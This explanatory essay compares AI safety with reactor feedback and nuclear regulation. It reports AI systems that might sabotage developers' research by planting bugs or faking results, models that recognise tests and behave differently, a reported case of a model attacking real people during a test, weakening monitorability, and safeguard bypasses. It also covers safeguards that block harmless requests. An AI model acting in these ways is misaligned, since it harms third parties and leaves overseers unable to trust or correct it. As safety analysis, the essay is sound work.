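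Whether this happens depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI and aligning the result. Salib thinks they will arrive in that order because each is harder than the one before. GPT-4 could already explain the risk, while only a few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. If alignment were the easiest of the three, an AI could improve itself without pausing, but then people would probably have solved alignment too.

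The economist Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with formal models. Salib considers two of the models' assumptions highly debatable: that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the reverse. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. That argument holds when the improvement leaves the AI's goal unchanged, so the disagreement is mainly about how hard it is for an AI to keep its goal fixed as it improves itself.

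Some improvements may barely change an AI's goal. In Eth and Davidson's example, the AI researchers become cheaper to run but no cleverer, and progress can still accelerate. Salib replies that even an exact copy could become a rival if its goal refers to itself, such as maximising the amount of metal that it bends itself. He also doubts that an AI could safely modify itself and then undo any change it disliked. In a shorter version of the paper, he argues that the modified system would want to keep its new goals.

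The argument also applies only to an AI that has goals of its own and acts to protect them. Salib excludes systems that people use as research tools, and much of today's automated research is closer to that kind of use. Claude has taken on a growing share of the work that leads to its successors, with no sign of the predicted reluctance. Even if most AIs held back, the ones that cared least about preserving their goals would improve first.

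Even if AIs did hold back from improving themselves, relying on this would be dangerous. Salib suggests that they might also stop people from building better systems, by putting bugs in researchers' code, corrupting their data or producing false results. An AI that did this would be sabotaging its developers instead of deferring to them. It would also stop holding back as soon as it learned how to align a successor with itself, whether or not its goals were good for people.

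### Limits that people choose

People can also decide to slow down. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a limit would be an operator's decision rather than built-in feedback, and would work only if other laboratories stopped too.

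OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure a few days later and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a laboratory close to the limit could use it to keep raising capability. It is also the stage of training that encourages reward hacking and tends to damage calibration.

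Tadepalli proposes limiting efficiency instead. In that model, holding the return on efficiency at or below 1 rules out an explosion however quickly AI takes over new tasks. This would mean reducing the return by about 6 per cent if it is 1.07, the central estimate, or by about 60 per cent if it is 2.52, the top of the range. Regulators would need much better measurements before they could set the limit, and companies would have a strong reason to resist it because efficiency makes AI cheaper to run.

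### Why slower progress is not the same as less harm

Slowing self-improvement changes when AI reaches a given level of capability. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a month and b = 1. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about 6 months with m = 1.2 and about 30 months with m = 0.7. Either way, the resulting system is equally capable. If it also has the same tendency to misbehave and people use it in the same way, its expected harm is the same.

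The extra two years are still valuable if people use them to make the system safer or prepare for its misuse. But the slowdown alone does neither, and a company could also use the time to give its existing models more access and more tasks, which can increase expected harm even if the models' capabilities don't improve.

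## Where the reactor comparison fails

Limiting a reactor's power removes much of the danger, but slowing an AI's progress does not by itself make the AI safe. Reactors are the easier case in other ways too, and some of these differences would remain even if someone found a negative feedback mechanism for AI.

### Known physics and learned behaviour

Engineers can explain why uranium-238 captures more neutrons when it is hot, so they can calculate how the effect changes with the fuel and the temperature. No one has a comparable theory for predicting an AI model's behavior in a new situation from its parameters.

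In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, describes how engineers build a device that has to work first time, such as a sensor for a solar probe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) The engineers start by establishing exactly what the device should do and what heat, vibration and interference it will meet. They then build a model that predicts the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts. During tests, they take many measurements and compare them with the model's predictions, because a mismatch can reveal something the model left out. They rely on the device only after realistic full-scale tests.

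EBR-II's shutdown tests followed much the same pattern, but Byrnes argues that AGI fails at the first step, because people can't specify in advance everything it should do. Suppose someone asks an AI to do what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AI that did only what people could specify beforehand would lose most of its value.

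Byrnes still thinks the engineering standard applies. AI systems will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to take power irreversibly, without any practice, just as the solar probe's sensor had to work on its first pass through the sun's outer atmosphere. A usable specification would presumably describe an AI's motives instead of its actions, and Byrnes thinks nobody is close to writing one. He also says AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for such work, and generally the desire.

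Reactor engineers also began without a complete theory. Argonne learned from operating EBR-I that the reactor's feedback had the wrong sign, and later used small tests to set the coefficients in its model of EBR-II. Some AI behaviour follows regular curves. For example, Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation held well beyond the data they fitted it to. A developer might therefore measure a model's feedback coefficient in small steps and extrapolate, without knowing why it has that value.

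But extrapolation works only while the same processes operate, and Argonne could use physics to judge whether they did. Byrnes gives the example of someone who fears that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with two tenths, would not show that the full bomb was safe.

A commenter replied that engineers could at least make language models 99.99 per cent reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes accepted that this may be possible, but compared it to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. A measured AI coefficient would likewise hold under the conditions in which it was measured, but nobody yet knows how far it would hold beyond them.

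### Models that recognise tests

EBR-II's fuel expanded by the same amount whether or not anyone was measuring it. An AI model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already far better at recognising tests than earlier models.

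The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of episodes in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

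Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. Anthropic's November report on Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the latter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The share of transcripts that reached 6 was:

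| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

The possible damage to an EBR-II style of proof is large. About 3,000 trials without a harmful action would normally support a limit of 1 harmful action in 1,000 tasks. Suppose, as a worst case, that a trial reveals nothing about real use whenever the model considers that it may be in a test. If that happens in 96 per cent of trials, only 120 of them count, and they support a much weaker limit:

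3 / 120 = 1 in 40

Restoring the original assurance would take 75,000 trials. Even then, the informative trials might not be typical, since a model is probably least suspicious in dull situations where it has little chance to do harm.

Some evidence suggests that models are in a different state during tests than in ordinary use, just as the Chernobyl reactor was in a different state at low power. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports that some earlier models showed signs of suspecting a test, without saying so, in 16 per cent of safety tests and 26 per cent of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1 per cent of normal use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognise tests.

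A model can also behave worse because it wrongly believes it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

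Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Tests can still largely reveal faults, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model has none.

One response is to gather more evidence from real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary, but that control should depend mainly on releasing models in stages and measuring their behaviour. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, showed its most worrying behaviour only after Anthropic had begun using it internally.

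Deploying an AI system in stages resembles EBR-II's gradual approach to full power, except that each stage exposes real people or systems to whatever problems the tests missed. It also depends on monitors catching those problems in time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

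### Mechanisms that people can remove

A developer can remove a model's safety feedback by retraining the model, but a control rod can't remove a reactor's. Even a rod that can overpower the feedback, as EBR-II's could, adds only a limited amount of reactivity and leaves the fuel's own response in place.

Commercial safeguards are even easier to separate from the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Offering both versions makes sense because people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as attackers. But it means the company sets how strong the safeguards are separately for each group of customers.

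Outsiders can also defeat safeguards. A UK government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that every system the AI Security Institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time its testers needed to find a general bypass method rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

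Safeguards that get in the way of useful work create pressure to loosen them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), promised to reduce these errors "as quickly as we can". By September, Anthropic was describing steps to address customers' feedback on safeguards and price in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026).

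Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models explains that the company kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and accepted that the margin would block some harmless requests. Greater capability led to more caution here, but only because managers chose it.

Competition makes that choice harder. Suppose two companies split a $10 billion market equally, and a company that drops a safety limit takes a tenth of the other's customers. Each company gains $0.5 billion by dropping the limit, whatever the other does. If both drop it, each still has $5 billion of the market, but neither has the limit.

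Regulation could change these incentives by forbidding developers to remove a limit. In the invented case, a regulator that caught one removal in four would have to fine the developer more than $2 billion to cancel the gain. Reactors needed regulation too, because their feedback is not always permanent, as the removable absorbers in Chernobyl's type of reactor showed.

Detecting when someone has removed the safety feedback may be the hardest part. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hatz also notes that publishing a model's parameters creates a risk with no direct nuclear parallel. Once other people have copies, the developer can no longer control what they change.

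### No single safe state

In an emergency, a reactor's operators know that they need to stop the chain reaction, keep the fuel below its temperature limit and provide enough cooling for the decay heat, and they can check all of this with instruments. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues cite the ability to return to a safe state as one reason the nuclear industry's approach does not carry over directly to AI.

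No instrument measures the harm from an AI the way instruments measure conditions in a reactor, because the same skill can be used to repair software or to break into it. Doing nothing may also be harmful. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave doctors unable to use the records in either system.

The right setting for an AI's safety limit depends on how the AI is used, whereas a reactor's fuel melts at the same temperature whatever people do with the electricity. Suppose 1,000 out of a million sessions with an AI are dangerous, and a limit halts 5 per cent of all sessions, including 900 of the dangerous ones. It then also halts 49,100 harmless sessions. If each needless halt does $20 of damage, the total is about $1 million, so the limit is worthwhile only if the dangerous sessions it stops would have done more than about $1,100 of damage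 each, on average. It would be well worth having against serious cyberattacks, but perhaps not against bad restaurant recommendations.

Designers can reduce the harm from stopping by providing a fallback. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user may still get some help. This works for questions, but a long task that an agent has half finished may be harder to hand over.

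Another reply is that designers need not specify everything an AI should do. A commenter on Byrnes's post cited the engineer Nancy Leveson, whose methods for preventing industrial accidents focus on outcomes to avoid and the states in which they could occur. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, its designers should keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm.

Byrnes's post had already discussed a version of this idea, in which the AI follows prohibitions such as "don't break the law". A capable AI that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes in even a long list. If the AI could reliably follow the spirit of the rules, a single rule against doing bad things would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that it will. This objection is strongest for an AI that runs a company. It is weaker for an agent that only needs to edit files in three folders, because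 designers can list the states to avoid and enforce the list with ordinary access rules.

### Many systems at once

Neutrons from one power reactor do not drive the chain reaction in another, so limiting the power of each core also limits the total. The main exception is a shared cause of failure, such as the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, which disabled external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries at once (Ee et al.).

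AI systems have much more in common with one another than reactors do. Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a situation that misleads one will probably mislead the others. They can also exchange messages and pass tasks to one another. If each agent may spend $100, 10,000 agents working together can spend $1 million. The group therefore needs a limit as well as each system, and one developer cannot impose a group limit on its rivals.

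Having many copies can also help. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that if 99.9 per cent of AI systems behaved well, the problem would become one of building a reliable system from unreliable parts, which engineers know something about. Suppose each copy wrongly approves a harmful action once in 1,000 cases, and every action needs approval from three copies. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmful action with probability

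0.001³ = one in a billion

But if half of each copy's errors come from a flaw that affects all three at once, the probability is about one in 2,000, so three copies are only twice as safe as one. Using different models would help to the extent that they make different mistakes, but when researchers tested nine language models as judges, the nine were only about as useful as two independent ones.

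### Whether safety measures could make the eventual failure worse

A safety measure could also do harm by letting a system become more powerful before it fails. In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would turn a minor accident into a fatal one.

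Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and the damage grows by a factor of g each year. If the chance of failure is p in every year without an earlier failure, then

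expected damage from the first failure = p / (1 − (1 − p)g)

With g = 1.1 and a 50 per cent chance of failure each year, the expected damage is 0.5/0.45 = 1.1 units. If a safety measure cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected damage rises to 0.1/0.01 = 10 units.

The example assumes that the yearly chance of failure never changes, which makes failure certain eventually. A feedback that became stronger with capability could lower that chance each year. If the chance started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be less than 20 per cent, and the expected damage would be at most 0.1/(1 − 0.55) = 0.22 units.

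The argument is therefore much weaker against a mechanism with a lasting negative coefficient than against one that fades as AI improves. Deference that depends on uncertainty might fade in this way. It could prevent small failures early on, then stop working once the AI is capable enough to cause a large one.

Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety can outpace danger "optimism", and give three reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on people, rules and devices, all of which are fallible. Safety also becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage takes little precision. And even if safety and danger are evenly matched on average, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, with worse results the later this happens. Built-in feedback would not need an operator to act, which would remove some of the sources of failure, but people would still have to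 design it correctly and leave it in place.

Critics might instead attack the second premise by trying to limit the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is usually harder than causing it, and that such measures may also delay the failure. They concede that the case is less clear when one measure both prevents a failure and limits its damage. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber hold on and give her something to grab if she fell.

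One could also object to the focus on the first failure, because people may learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. Reactor history gives some support to each side. Argonne learned from EBR-I's meltdown, but the accident was tolerable only because the core was so small.

The argument counts only disasters, so it gives little weight to what people learn from smaller incidents. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, none of which came close to causing 10,000 deaths. Such incidents can lead developers to act before a disaster, if safety measures do not hide them.

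One part of the argument does not assume that doom is certain. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, and progress may speed up. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which, similarly, spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety, as it might if one accident set off others.

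### What researchers think does transfer

Hatz sorts the nuclear comparisons into four areas, none of which is reactor physics: the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's central finding is that comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people consider, or show them what will not work. The Baruch Plan, a 1940s American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Rivals might reject an AI agreement for the same reason.

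The literature on domestic regulation comes closest to the question of safe design, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic. One proposal is to borrow the principle of "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds. Others would adapt the nuclear industry's reporting of accidents and near misses, or its rules on who pays for damage. Outside reviewers would need enough access to check what developers submit. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal report, expect different terms for future reviews.

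Ee and colleagues take three principles from nuclear "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. The layers should be independent, so that one event cannot defeat them all. They should differ in design, in case one type has a hidden fault, and there should be backups.

An accident in 1961 shows why one layer of safety is not enough. An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms were out of action, and only a simple low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. A self-limiting AI would also need backups, as even EBR-II did during its pump tests.

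Ee and colleagues advise against copying the nuclear industry's specific measures. Reactors come in a few well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a standard course, from a damaged core to the release of radioactive material. Engineers can also estimate how often hardware will fail, which is much harder to do for software. Ee and colleagues recommend cybersecurity as a better model for AI, because its defenders also have to protect fast-changing systems from attackers who keep looking for new weaknesses.
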